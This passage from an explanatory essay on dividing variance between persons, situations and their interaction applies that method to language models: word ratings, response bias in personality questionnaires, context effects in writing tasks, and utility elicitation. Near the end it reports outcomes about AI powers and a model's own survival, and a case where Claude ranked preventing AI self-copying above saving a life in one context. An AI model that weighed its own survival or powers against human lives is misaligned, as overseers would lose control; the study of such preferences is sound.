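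His solution, taken from Cronbach's group, is to turn the other variable into a profile too, over the same partners. He can then test whether the friend Ann finds unusually supportive also puts her in an unusually good mood. Two laboratory studies, in which people had several conversations with the same partners, found that this is usually the case. Kenny reports that in a later study of marines and college roommates, support correlated .54 with good moods and −.44 with bad ones when both were measured this way.

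An ordinary survey that finds happier people reporting more support could not show this. Happy people may see everyone as supportive, they may have friends whom anyone would find supportive, or they may have found friends who suit them. Matching the profiles isolates the last possibility, but it doesn't show what causes what. Ann may be cheerful with a friend because she feels supported, or feel supported because she is cheerful.

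Lakey and Catherine Lutz proposed in 2001 that people disagree about the same partner because they give different weight to the same traits. If Ann gives agreeableness a weight of 0.5 and Ben gives it none, a partner's agreeableness score of 3 adds 1.5 points to Ann's rating of the partner's supportiveness and nothing to Ben's. Lutz and Lakey had people rate written descriptions of more than 100 potential supporters and calculated each person's weights from the ratings. The weights differed significantly from person to person. Interactions could plausibly arise this way, but ratings of written descriptions don't show how much of the disagreement about real friends this weighting explains.

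A good explanation should also help with prediction. In a 2015 study, students in three large college classes watched short videos of several instructors teaching ("teaching trailers") and, later in the semester, heard an hour-long lecture from each. Each student's pattern of ratings for the videos predicted which instructors that student would find unusually effective. Similarly, people's reactions to strangers in a brief first conversation predicted which of them they would find unusually supportive weeks and months later. These predictions are stronger evidence of a lasting interaction than a large percentage of variance from one sitting. But Lakey gives no correlations for either, so it is hard to judge whether such predictions would be accurate enough to assign students to teachers.

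Both forecasts needed a sample of each person's reaction to each partner. For partners whom someone has never met, Lakey suggests using the person's weights, much as a music service might recommend new songs based on features of the songs a listener already likes. But someone else has to describe the new partner, and agreement between observers typically accounts for only about 30% of the variance in personality ratings. If the observers find a man agreeable and Ann eventually doesn't, the forecast will fail even if it represents her tastes well.

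Sorting people and situations into a few types is simpler, but it can miss a strong interaction. Researchers on depression predicted that dependent people would react badly to trouble in relationships and self-critical people to failures at work or in training, but the results did not replicate well. As with the experiments that sorted people into high and low scorers, this doesn't rule out a strong interaction. In Lakey's simulated data, two types of person and two types of event capture the whole interaction in one arrangement of the scores and none of it in another. He therefore recommends measuring each person in each situation first and looking for types afterwards.

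Studies of some of the most important people in our lives can't separate the partner effect from the interaction. This is usually true of mothers, for example, because hardly anyone except brothers and sisters has the same mother. Lakey thinks researchers can still treat the two combined as mostly interaction for perceived support, since crossed studies have found small partner effects there. It would be a mistake to assume the same for leadership, where the partner effect is the largest component.

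## Language models rating words and answering personality questionnaires

Language models suit a crossed design better than people do. A researcher can put the same question to every model as many times as necessary, each time in a fresh conversation, without boredom or memory of earlier answers affecting the results. For several years researchers have used this convenience to give models human personality questionnaires, and concluded that one model is more agreeable or more cautious than another. But a model can also score high because it tends to give high numbers, whatever the question.

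Two studies from 2026 tested whether differences between models go beyond this kind of response bias. Dirk Wulff of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin is an author of both, but their conclusions seem opposed. One found that models have individuality, and the other found that their apparent psychological profiles are mostly an artifact.

### Ten models and 107,083 words

The first study, *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026), used single words as the situations. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rated 107,083 words on 14 scales from research on word meaning. The scales included how pleasant, exciting, funny, and masculine or feminine a word is, and how strongly one experiences the thing it names by taste or touch. Each model rated each word five times on each scale, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. The models included Google's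 Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4, and two sizes each of OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3.

For each scale, they fitted the equation

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}$$

where *i* is the word, *j* the model and *k* the repetition. This is the same division as in the worked table of persons and situations, with repetitions added so that the interaction and the residual come apart. The labels are different, however, and "Trait" is easy to misread. It refers to the words, not the models. If every model rates "funeral" as unpleasant, that agreement counts as Trait.

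| Term | Kriegmair and Wulff's label | Term used here | Average share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau_i$ | Trait | Situation effect | 32.1% |
| $\iota_{ij}$ | Idiosyncrasy | Interaction | 16.9% |
| $\beta_j$ and $\epsilon_{ijk}$ | Bias and Residual | Model effect and residual | 51% together |

The conclusion depends on how the 51% divides between the model effect and the residual. Kriegmair and Wulff write that the situation effect dominates, and that models have genuine individuality if the interaction is substantial and larger than the model effect. If "dominates" means that the situation effect is the largest component, these averages can't satisfy both statements. If the model effect were smaller than the interaction (16.9%), the residual would be more than 34%, which is larger than the situation effect (32.1%).

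The size of the residual also depends partly on the researchers' choice of temperature. They ran the models at 1.0, which makes the answers vary at random. At zero, a model gives almost the same answer every time, so the residual would nearly disappear and the other shares would grow, even though the models would be the same.

The model effect is the least certain of the four components because it is estimated from only ten models. With nine degrees of freedom, its standard error is about half the estimate. The interaction has nearly a million degrees of freedom on each scale.

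### Is the interaction more than noise?

Kriegmair and Wulff tested whether chance could produce an interaction this large by simulating ratings without one. They drew new word and model effects with the variances they had estimated, added random noise, and ran the same analysis. Across 100 simulations for each scale, the interaction that the analysis wrongly detected was below 0.033% of the variance. The smallest interaction in the real ratings, for pleasantness, was 4.8%.

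With more than five million ratings per scale, even a tiny interaction would have passed this test. A more useful question is how well a model's profile over the words would repeat. Even if the residual made up the entire 51%, two profiles that each averaged five ratings per word would have an expected correlation of

$$\frac{16.9}{16.9 + 51/5} = .62$$

This is higher than the .47 for verbal aggression among the children at the summer camp, but the children met different provocations on different days, while the models received the same prompt again. The interaction repeats in that a model gives similar numbers to the same words under the same instructions. Each scale had only one prompt, so there was no test of whether the interaction would hold if the instructions were reworded.

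The wording of the instructions could have affected ratings on the excitement scale, where 1 meant "excited" and 9 meant "calm". A model that treated high numbers as excitement would give ratings opposite to the others', and the analysis would count this as interaction even if the model associated the same words with excitement. The interaction on this scale was 22.6%, the second largest of all. There is no direct evidence that any model made this mistake, but a second prompt with the numbers reversed would have shown whether any did.

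A response style can also enter the interaction when one model uses the ends of the scale more than another. Suppose one model rates three words 1, 4 and 7 and another rates them 3, 4 and 5. Both average 4, so there is no model effect, and both put the words in the same order. But the word averages are 2, 4 and 6, which leaves remainders of −1, 0 and +1 for the first model and +1, 0 and −1 for the second. The whole interaction comes from the first model's more extreme ratings. Kriegmair and Wulff mention extreme responding as a response style, but their Bias term removes only a tendency to rate everything higher or lower.

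Their second analysis is stronger evidence against this explanation. They predicted each model's deviations (its estimated interaction effects for individual words) on one scale from its own deviations on the other 13. Then they tried to make the same prediction from each of the other models' deviations. A model might, for instance, rate certain words as both unusually masculine and unusually exciting when other models do not.

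On average, a model's own deviations explained between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much variance as another model's did. With the raw ratings, the ratio was only 1.16 to 1.49, because much of a raw rating is common to all the models. If the models had differed only in how widely they spread their ratings, every model's deviations would be a multiple of the same word averages. Another model's deviations would then predict about as well as its own, and the ratio would be close to 1. So at least some of the interaction is a pattern specific to each model. The ratios don't measure how accurate the predictions were, because explaining 6% of the variance instead of 2% gives the same ratio as explaining 60% instead of 20%.

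The interaction accounted for 4.8% of the variance for pleasantness, 9.7 to 18.0% for the five senses, and 34.0% for masculinity and femininity. Pleasantness was the only scale calculated as the difference between two opposite ratings, one for how positive each word was and one for how negative. A model's tendency to give high numbers raises both ratings, so subtracting cancels it out. That may be one reason the interaction was small for pleasantness, although the models' ratings probably also agree more on whether "murder" is unpleasant than on whether "table" is masculine.

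Even perfectly reliable word ratings don't establish how a model will behave. A model that rates "knife" as unusually exciting may give ordinary advice to someone who asks about knives. Kriegmair and Wulff's claim that a model's ratings of so many words effectively reveal how it would evaluate almost any situation is therefore too strong. They leave open whether the deviations in ratings persist in a fuller context or predict any other behavior.

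### The forward–reverse test

A good personality questionnaire has a check for response bias that most of the word scales lack. It includes both forward-worded items, such as "I worry about things", and reverse-worded items, such as "I keep my cool". Agreeing with the first counts toward neuroticism, and agreeing with the second counts against it. An anxious person should therefore agree with the first and disagree with the second, while someone who agrees with everything will agree with both.

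Language models often agree both with questionnaire items that describe a trait and with reverse-worded items that describe its opposite. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave a 50-item questionnaire to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and compared their answers with those of about a million people. They scored every item so that a higher number meant more of the trait, then subtracted the average for reverse-worded items from the average for forward-worded ones. On a five-point scale, the difference was close to zero for people on average, 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models. GPT-4's difference was higher than that of 89% of the people.

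In the second of the 2026 studies, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turned this comparison into a general test. They assume that respondent *i*'s answer to item *j* is

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait and $b_i$ is the response bias. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-worded item and −1 for a reverse-worded one. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, so a respondent's mean answers to the two kinds of item are approximately

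$$\bar{R}_f = \theta_i + b_i \qquad \bar{R}_r = 2m - \theta_i + b_i$$

A stronger trait raises the first mean and lowers the second, while a stronger bias raises both. If trait and bias are independent of each other, the two means therefore have a covariance equal to the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar{R}_f, \bar{R}_r) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, the correlation between the means is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it is positive. Both means have the same variance, $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$, so the correlation ρ also gives the share of the variation that is due to bias:

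$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

The same two means give an estimate for each respondent. Suppose a model's answers on a scale from 1 to 5, with midpoint 3, average 4.2 on forward-worded neuroticism items and 3.6 on reverse-worded ones. Half the difference gives the trait and half the sum gives the bias:

$$\hat\theta = 3 + \frac{4.2 - 3.6}{2} = 3.3 \qquad \hat{b} = \frac{4.2 + 3.6}{2} - 3 = 0.9$$

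The model is slightly more neurotic than the midpoint and strongly inclined to agree. It would score 4.2 and look very neurotic on the forward-worded items alone, but score 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 and look calm on the reverse-worded items alone. The gap of 1.8 is twice the bias toward agreeing. Sühr's group calculated this same gap, so their figures of 0.6 and 1.5 correspond to biases of 0.3 and 0.75.

The test also works for choices. A model that always picks the lottery labeled B will appear risk-seeking when B is the risky option and risk-averse when A is. If the risky option always has the same label, the task cannot distinguish a preference for risk from a tendency to pick that label.

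### What 56 models answered

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item inventory of the five-factor traits and 24 scales and tasks that measure attitudes to risk, making 29 instruments when each trait is counted separately. Forty-six of the models were open-weight and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. They presented each item in a new conversation, at a temperature of zero. For comparison, they used existing answers to the personality inventory from 20,993 people.

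The correlations between forward and reverse means had opposite signs in models and people:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 models | +.73 | +.64 | +.81 | +.61 | +.68 |
| 20,993 people | −.73 | −.74 | −.75 | −.69 | −.82 |

By the formula, bias accounts for (1 + .68)/2, or 84%, of the variation between models in neuroticism, compared with 9% of the variation between people. Across all five traits, its share is 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people.

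Five of the models each answered every item with the same number. Leaving them out lowers the correlations to between +.55 and +.74, so bias would still account for more than three-quarters of the variation. When Meyer and colleagues removed the reverse-worded items that contained a negation, the correlations changed by at most .08. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that models handle negation badly and so misunderstand reverse-worded items.

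Some models tended toward high numbers and others toward low ones, so the bias was not a general tendency to agree, and it is hard to explain by sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The bias was stable within the personality inventory but less stable between questionnaires and choice tasks. A model can therefore have a repeatable response bias that gives no information about the trait named on the questionnaire.

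The 81–90% figure mostly describes open-weight models, many of them small. Among these models, bias declined only slightly with size, and not significantly on any trait. The proprietary models were less biased, scoring 0.23 on an index that averages the size of the bias over the instruments with both forward and reverse items, compared with 0.48 for the open-weight models and 0.09 for the average human. The human figure somewhat understates the bias of individuals, because averaging people's answers cancels biases in opposite directions. The proprietary models were about as biased as a typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Their forward and reverse means were still positively correlated, though less strongly than in the whole panel. With only ten models, that correlation is very uncertain, and it would be a mistake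 to apply the 81–90% figure to proprietary models.

### Why biased questionnaires look reliable

Meyer and colleagues found that a questionnaire's reliability in language models depended almost entirely on its proportion of reverse-worded items. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between that proportion and the average correlation between items was −.95 in models and −.41 in people. Earlier researchers had often taken high reliability as a sign that a questionnaire measured something real in a model.

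When all or nearly all items were worded in the same direction, Cronbach's alpha for the models was between .85 and .96, which most psychologists would consider good or excellent. When about half of the items were reverse-worded, the average correlation between items fell to around zero, and on one choice task alpha was −.52.

Bias alone can make alpha negative when some items are reverse-worded. Suppose four items measure only bias, and two of them are reverse-worded. After the researcher rescores those two, a model that tends to choose high numbers has two high scores and two low ones. Of the six pairs of items, two have matching scores and four have opposite scores, so the average correlation is negative. If all four items were forward-worded, all six pairs would match and alpha would be high, although the items would still measure only bias.

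The pattern held under ten ways of presenting the questions, including one in which models could see the preceding items and one with the answer options in reverse order. Reversing the options for every item does not help, because all the items still list their options in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing them for half of the items instead, but have not tested this.

### How the two results fit together

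The two studies seem to disagree partly because they use "trait" for different things. In Meyer and colleagues' equation, a trait belongs to the model. In raw answers to a balanced questionnaire, however, it does not appear as a model effect. Take the model from the worked example as A, and add a model B with a trait of 3.7 and a bias of −0.5:

| | Forward-worded items | Reverse-worded items | Model mean |
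|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| B | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Item mean | 3.7 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

The means for models A and B are 3.9 and 2.5, so the model effects are +0.7 and −0.7, which come entirely from the difference in bias. B's stronger trait appears only in the remainders, which are −0.2 and +0.2 for A and +0.2 and −0.2 for B, so the difference in trait is an interaction between the model and the wording of the items.

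If the researcher first rescores the reverse-worded items, the trait moves into the model effect and the bias moves into the interaction. A's scores become 4.2 and 2.4, B's become 3.2 and 4.2, and the model means are 3.3 and 3.7, exactly the two models' trait values. So which component contains the bias and which contains the trait depends on how the answers are scored.

Every word scale except pleasantness ran in only one direction, so Kriegmair and Wulff's Bias term may include more than bias. For morality, models rated how strongly they agreed that they related a word to morality or rules, and Kriegmair and Wulff report a substantial model effect. A model with high ratings might favor high numbers, or it might connect more words with morality than other models do. Telling these apart would require a reverse-worded version of the statement.

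The questionnaire study leaves out most of what the word study calls individuality. If a model agrees with "I worry about things" but not with other forward-worded neuroticism items, Meyer and colleagues' equation treats this as noise. They compare only the shares of the general trait and the general bias. Both results can therefore be right, because models may differ reliably in how they respond to particular words while hardly differing in broad traits such as neuroticism.

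A trait that all the models share equally also adds nothing to the variation between them, even if they all score high on it, as they would if every model were strongly agreeable. In the table, A and B average 3.5 on the trait, half a point above the midpoint, and this appears as the difference between the two item means. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, found signs of such a shared tendency. They gave a five-factor inventory to 244 models and compared some of them with their base versions, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The later training systematically moved scores toward socially desirable traits. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores, and four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of .92 or more.

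So the case against personality profiles is strongest when someone uses them to tell models apart. It is weaker against the claim that models in general have some tendency, but Meyer and colleagues' estimates give that claim little support either. Once bias was removed, most models were close to the midpoint of each trait.

### The defense of questionnaire scores

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known defense of personality scores for models and predates both studies. The researchers tested 18 models with the same 300-item inventory that Meyer's group later used. They gave each model 1,250 combinations of instructions and short biographies, which mentioned details such as a favorite holiday or a liking for remodeling homes. For larger models trained to follow instructions, the scores were reliable, agreed with those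 from a second five-factor inventory, and were related to 11 other questionnaires roughly as expected in people. When the researchers used prompts to strengthen or weaken a trait, the model's social media posts changed accordingly.

This evidence is about variation within one model. Each combination of instructions and biography stands in for a person, so the correlations show that a model can portray different characters consistently. A bias shared by all 1,250 combinations does not affect these correlations, so Serapio-García's group could be right about the characters while Meyer's group is right that the default scores of different models mostly reflect bias. However, some of the combinations also changed the answer format, for example from numbers to letters. If the bias changed with the format, it could have made separate scales rise and fall together.

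Other evidence counts against the defense on its own terms. Sühr's group had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 answer another inventory as 100 different characters, and none of the models reproduced the five separate traits found in people. GPT-4 came closest to treating forward- and reverse-worded items as opposites.

A score could still be useful if it predicted what a model does. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behavior in realistic tasks, and found at best weak agreement. One possible reason is that the tests were written for people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, built a 300-item questionnaire around things that language models do and gave it to 25 models. Their scores did not predict their behavior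 either.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, offer a partial defense. They argue that broad traits predict specific actions poorly even in people, and that researchers should ask about the specific action instead. They asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes in four tasks, then had them do the tasks: a risky card game and tests of whether the model goes along with a mistaken majority, is honest about its own confidence, and shows implicit bias. Each model did this under 54 settings, which varied factors including the system prompt and the randomness of its answers.

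Leaving out the implicit bias test, the average correlation between answers to the questions and behavior on the task was .40 when both were in the same conversation, about as high as in studies of people. Five-factor scores predicted almost nothing. On the implicit bias test, the correlation was −.59, so a model gave more stereotyped answers under settings in which it expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias.

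Much of this agreement depended on the model's own answers being in the same conversation as the task. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the task to a separate conversation, the correlation for honesty fell from .67 to .53, while the correlation for going along with the majority fell from .47 to −.07. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clear positive relationship overall. For the largest Qwen model, the overall correlation fell from .72 to −.14.

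On the majority test, models' stated intentions correlated .59 between the two arrangements, while their behavior correlated −.02. A model could therefore give similar questionnaire answers both times but act differently once the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation.

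## Models given the same questions in five writing tasks

In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments, models behaved differently once their own questionnaire answers were no longer in the conversation. In ordinary use, the context is more often a task, such as writing a school essay or a news article, that requires the model to take a view on something. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) call this task the deployment context in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They compared a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a vlog script, and a "neutral" condition that names none of these.

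### Emotion and personality in 22,500 texts

Trhlik and colleagues report separate shares for the model, the context and the interaction in only one experiment, an exploratory study in their paper's appendix. Nine models wrote about the same 100 topics, from physics to sports, in all five contexts. Each model wrote five texts per topic in each context, so the crossed design has 45 cells of 500 texts. Two classifiers, programs trained to recognize emotion or personality in writing, scored every text on 11 traits: six basic emotions and the five-factor traits. The researchers then averaged the scores in each cell and divided up the variation among the 45 averages. The table gives results for six of the traits and the average over all 11.

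| Trait | Model | Context | Interaction | Agreement between contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 48% | 43% | 9% | .90 |
| Agreeableness | 65% | 5% | 29% | .75 |
| Anger | 46% | 14% | 41% | .69 |
| Openness | 37% | 49% | 14% | .67 |
| Joy | 9% | 71% | 21% | .50 |
| Fear | 9% | 72% | 20% | .36 |
| Average of all 11 | 40% | 40% | 20% | .66 |

Format accounts for far more of the variation in joy and fear than the model does. Anger has the largest interaction between model and format, nearly as large as the model effect, so a model that wrote angrier essays than the others did not necessarily write angrier vlogs.

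These appear to be sum-of-squares shares. With nine models and five contexts, the average split of 40, 40 and 20 corresponds to variance components of about 34% for models, 41% for contexts and 25% for the interaction. Either way, the interaction is the smallest component, whereas in Endler and Hunt's anxiety questionnaires it was larger than either the person or the situation component.

The two results aren't directly comparable, because an average over 500 texts contains much less noise than a single text. Suppose the variance of single texts were 1 for models, 1 for contexts, 0.5 for the interaction and 100 for the residual. The model would then account for 1% of the variation between texts. Averaging 500 texts per cell would cut the residual to 0.2 and raise the model's share of the variation between cell averages to 37%. The remaining residual would be counted mostly as interaction.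 The 40% therefore describes models' long-run averages and doesn't measure how well one could tell two models apart from one essay each.

The averages also hardly differed. To show their size, Trhlik and colleagues subtracted from each score the score of a text that GPT-5.2 had written on the same topic. The same reference text applied to every model and context, so subtracting its score doesn't change the shares. The median cell was 0.3 percentage points from the reference, and the most distant was 8 points away. On each of the five-factor traits, all 45 cells lay within 1.6 points of one another. The models may write with nearly the same personality, or the classifier may not be sensitive enough to detect the differences. Either way, models account for 40% of very little variation, so their effect is small. The researchers take the result as a sign that rankings of models by trait "are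 noisier than they look", and they don't claim that models behave very differently from one context to another.

The last column of the table is Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which measures how far the five contexts agree in ranking the nine models. It runs from 0 to 1. The context effect has no influence on it, since it leaves the models' order alone. The average of .66 is less impressive than it sounds, since five random rankings would average .20. The corresponding average correlation between two contexts' rankings is

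$$\bar\rho = \frac{5 \times .66 - 1}{5 - 1} = .58$$

Vlogs differed most from the other four contexts, with an average correlation of only .36. Extraversion was the only trait on which the same model ranked first in all five contexts. But the scores were so close together that a small change could make two models swap places. In 990 comparisons of a model's rank on the same trait in two contexts, the confidence intervals of the two ranks failed to overlap only 131 times.

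### Choosing between countries

In the paper's main experiments, five models chose between two options instead of writing freely. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each prompt opened with a line such as "You are writing a reddit post", gave the two options, and ended with an instruction to work in that format and pick one. The model could reason for several hundred words before choosing. Every pair appeared in both orders to guard against a response bias toward the first option.

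The first of these experiments used 15 countries as the options. Four of the six questions were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes" or cooler people, and the other two were about democracy and life expectancy. Each model answered 126,000 prompts.

Trhlik and colleagues did not partition the variance of these choices. Their main test checks whether one model, given one question, chooses differently in two contexts. A difference could come from a context effect or from an interaction, and one model's choices can't show which. One row of the worked table has the same limitation. A scored 14 before the speech and 11 before the date, and those scores alone can't show that most people find dates more frightening.

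The choices differed significantly in 111 of 300 comparisons (37%), whereas chance alone would produce about 15. The rate was 40% for questions of taste and 31% for factual questions.

To test whether any small change to a prompt would have as large an effect, the researchers reran Llama 3.3 70B with paraphrased instructions ("You are composing a reddit post") and, separately, at five other temperatures.

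| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

The temperature result is what one would expect at the 5% significance level if temperature made no difference. Counts of significant results don't measure the size of a change, but the sizes show the same pattern. On questions of taste, Llama's rankings of the countries changed more between contexts, where they correlated .92 on average, than between wordings, where they correlated about .98.

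This is good evidence that the task matters more than the phrasing, although it comes from one model and one alternative wording per context. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, however, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models survey questions with agree–disagree scales and found that changes of form could have large effects. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for words instead of a number, often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. Choices between two options, asked in both orders, seem more robust than rating scales.

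One result from the country experiment helps separate the effects of model and context. In *The Silicon Gaze* (2026), Francisco Kerche and two colleagues put 20.3 million such questions to GPT-4o-mini and concluded that it consistently favors the richer countries of the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues measured how many places higher a model ranked northern countries than southern ones. On questions of taste, this gap moved by 1.9 places on average across the contexts. All five models shifted toward the South when writing a vlog and toward the North in the neutral condition, which is a context effect. The models also differed in their overall leanings, which is a model effect. Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned toward the South, while Llama 3.3 70B favored the North in every context, by 2.7 places in the neutral condition and 0.7 in a vlog. Someone who knew only the neutral figure would correctly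 predict the direction of Llama's bias in a vlog but greatly overestimate its size.

### Lives, money and AI shutdown

The second choice experiment tests a stronger claim about what models are like. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that large language models have coherent value systems, which emerge as the models grow. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact. They then looked for a single set of utilities that would account for each model's choices. Their equation, which goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, gives each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², and predicts the probability of choosing outcome A over outcome B as

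$$\Pr(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the equation fits well, the model chooses as though it were following a single ranking of the outcomes, with some noise.

In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities fitted to GPT-4o predicted 92.0% of the choices left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a program that chose at random. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and reached an average accuracy of 94.4%, though it also reports a gap between these utilities and what the models do.

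Mazeika and colleagues checked that GPT-4o's utilities stayed consistent across six other languages, typing errors, different labels for the options, and a long stretch of software engineering placed before the question. The engineering was unrelated to the choice, and none of their tests required a model to choose in order to complete a task.

Trhlik and colleagues used 50 outcomes in that test, most of them about human lives, money, animals, the powers of AI systems, a model's own survival, and world events. They collected choices between every pair of outcomes and fitted a separate set of utilities in each context.

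The broad ordering of outcomes barely changed between contexts, with rankings from two contexts correlating .96 on average. But a list that includes both nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease will produce high correlations almost regardless of how the outcomes in between are ranked, just as a wide range of threats inflated the situation component in the anxiety studies. Among the 14 outcomes about human life, which all involve one death averted or one healthy year added somewhere in the world, the average correlation was .88, and the least similar pair of contexts correlated .71.

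Individual outcomes moved more than the overall correlation suggests. Across the five models, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts, though with ten pairs to compare, that figure is bound to be high. Of the individual comparisons, 21.9% were significant, and the average move was 2.5 places out of 50. Small moves can still matter. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above saving one life in six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog and for none in the other three contexts.

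The researchers describe Claude as the most context-sensitive model and Llama 3.1 8B as the least, and suggest that sensitivity increases with capability. Their figures on utilities don't support this very well. Between contexts, 33% of Claude's ranks and 12% of Llama's changed significantly, but the average size of the change was 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. Llama was probably noisier, which makes a change of the same size harder to detect. In the free-writing experiment, Claude's rank among the nine models varied less with context than any other model's.

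### What happens to the exchange rates

The most widely quoted result in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would give up about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. No one asked GPT-4o about that trade directly. Mazeika and colleagues had it choose between different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country,

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

where *N* is the number of lives. If two countries have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate between them is $e^{\Delta b/a}$, with Δb standing for the difference between their values of *b*. Suppose that *a* is 0.5. A difference of 1.15 in utility then gives a rate of ten to one, and a difference of 0.80 gives about five to one. A modest change in the utilities could therefore halve the rate, or double it.

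Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's in each of the five contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest, which they report as a shift in exchange rates. This is a reasonable measure of how much utilities move relative to one another, but 2.47 is not the factor by which a trade of American for Japanese lives would change.

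The measure also tends to overstate the shifts. Noise alone makes the largest of five estimates bigger than the smallest, so their ratio is above 1 even if nothing has changed, and there is no figure for how much the ratios would vary if the experiment were repeated. When the utility in the denominator is close to zero, a small change in it changes the ratio greatly, which is probably why a tenth of the pairs shifted by a factor of about 22 or more. The rates at which models exchanged large sums of money for a human life should be less affected, and their median shift was smaller, at 1.89.

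Much of the shift also depended on letting the models reason, whereas Mazeika and colleagues had allowed only a one-letter answer. When Trhlik and colleagues removed the reasoning from Qwen3, its median shift fell to 1.36 from 2.33 or 2.47 (the paper gives both figures). The money-for-life rate hardly changed, falling from 1.89 to 1.79. In the country experiment, by contrast, removing the reasoning from Llama 3.3 70B raised the number of significant differences between contexts from 22 to 41 out of 60, partly because its answers became more consistent within each context. Reasoning therefore seems to account for much of the change in exchange rates, but it isn't the source of the context effect.

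Reasoning may also weaken the original result. According to *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, an online discussion, Mazeika said that letting models reason brings the exchange rates between lives much closer to one to one. He suggested thinking of the results without and with reasoning as fast and slow judgments.

### Whether coherent preferences have to be stable

The two papers are less opposed than they seem. A set of preferences is coherent if it contains no contradictions, such as preferring a car to a horse, a horse to a kayak, and a kayak to a car. A model could have one coherent ranking for news articles and another for Reddit posts. Accuracy on held-out choices would not reveal this, because those choices come from the same kind of prompt as the rest. Trhlik and colleagues themselves fit utilities within each context. Their results count against treating the utilities from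 one kind of prompt as the model's values in general, though even that looks fairly safe for the broad ordering of very good and very bad outcomes.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) raises a separate objection to coherence itself by testing a stricter requirement. If a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Every model in the study violated this requirement significantly on every set of choices, and by more than a single ranking with the same kind of noise on every outcome could explain. These violations are compatible with 92% accuracy because most pairs of outcomes are easy to order. They also don't quite refute Mazeika's group, whose equation allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. If C is so vague that its utility varies widely, a model may choose A over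 C only slightly more than half the time, even though it firmly prefers A to B.

Khan and colleagues object to the forced choice. They found that when GPT-4o could also answer that it had no preference, it valued lives in different countries equally. Mazeika and colleagues argue that forced choices already allow for indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was listed as option A. When the sum was $1,000 or $10,000, its choice didn't depend on the order. Averaging over both orders counts "always A" as a 50–50 split, which makes the utilities fit much better.

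That explanation is convincing for the car, but it doesn't explain the results for lives. If GPT-4o were indifferent between countries, averaging should have produced equal utilities even without a neutral option. It may lean slightly toward some countries, which only a forced choice reveals, or a neutral option may give it an acceptable way to avoid an offensive answer. In either case, the unequal exchange rates are specific to prompts that require a choice.

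It is also unclear whether changing the context changes a model's preferences at all. A journalist may write one thing in a newspaper and another on Reddit without changing opinions, because the two audiences want different things. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a shift in preferences from a shift in the model's estimate of what the user expects. They chose writing tasks over assigned characters because a task doesn't assign the model an identity, though the vlog comes close, since the model has to write in the first person for whoever will read the script aloud. The distinction may not matter for predicting the model's choices, but it matters a great deal to the claim that models have values of their own.

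### The bare question as a context

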